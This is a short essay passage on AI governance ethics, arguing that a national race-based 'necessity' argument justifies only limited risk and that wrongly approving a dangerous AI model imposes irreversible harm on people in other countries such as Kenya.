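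This may be a sound reason for an American government not to stop completely while others continue. But it is an argument from necessity, so it holds only while the necessity lasts, and it can't justify more risk than the competition requires. A government that relied on it could still share its safety evidence with foreign reviewers and count deaths abroad equally with deaths at home.

One country can more easily justify refusing a model than approving one. If American officials block a dangerous model, people in Kenya may lose a medicine or wait longer for it, and that loss matters. But they can still accept the technology later. If the officials wrongly approve the model, nobody in Kenya can reverse the decision.
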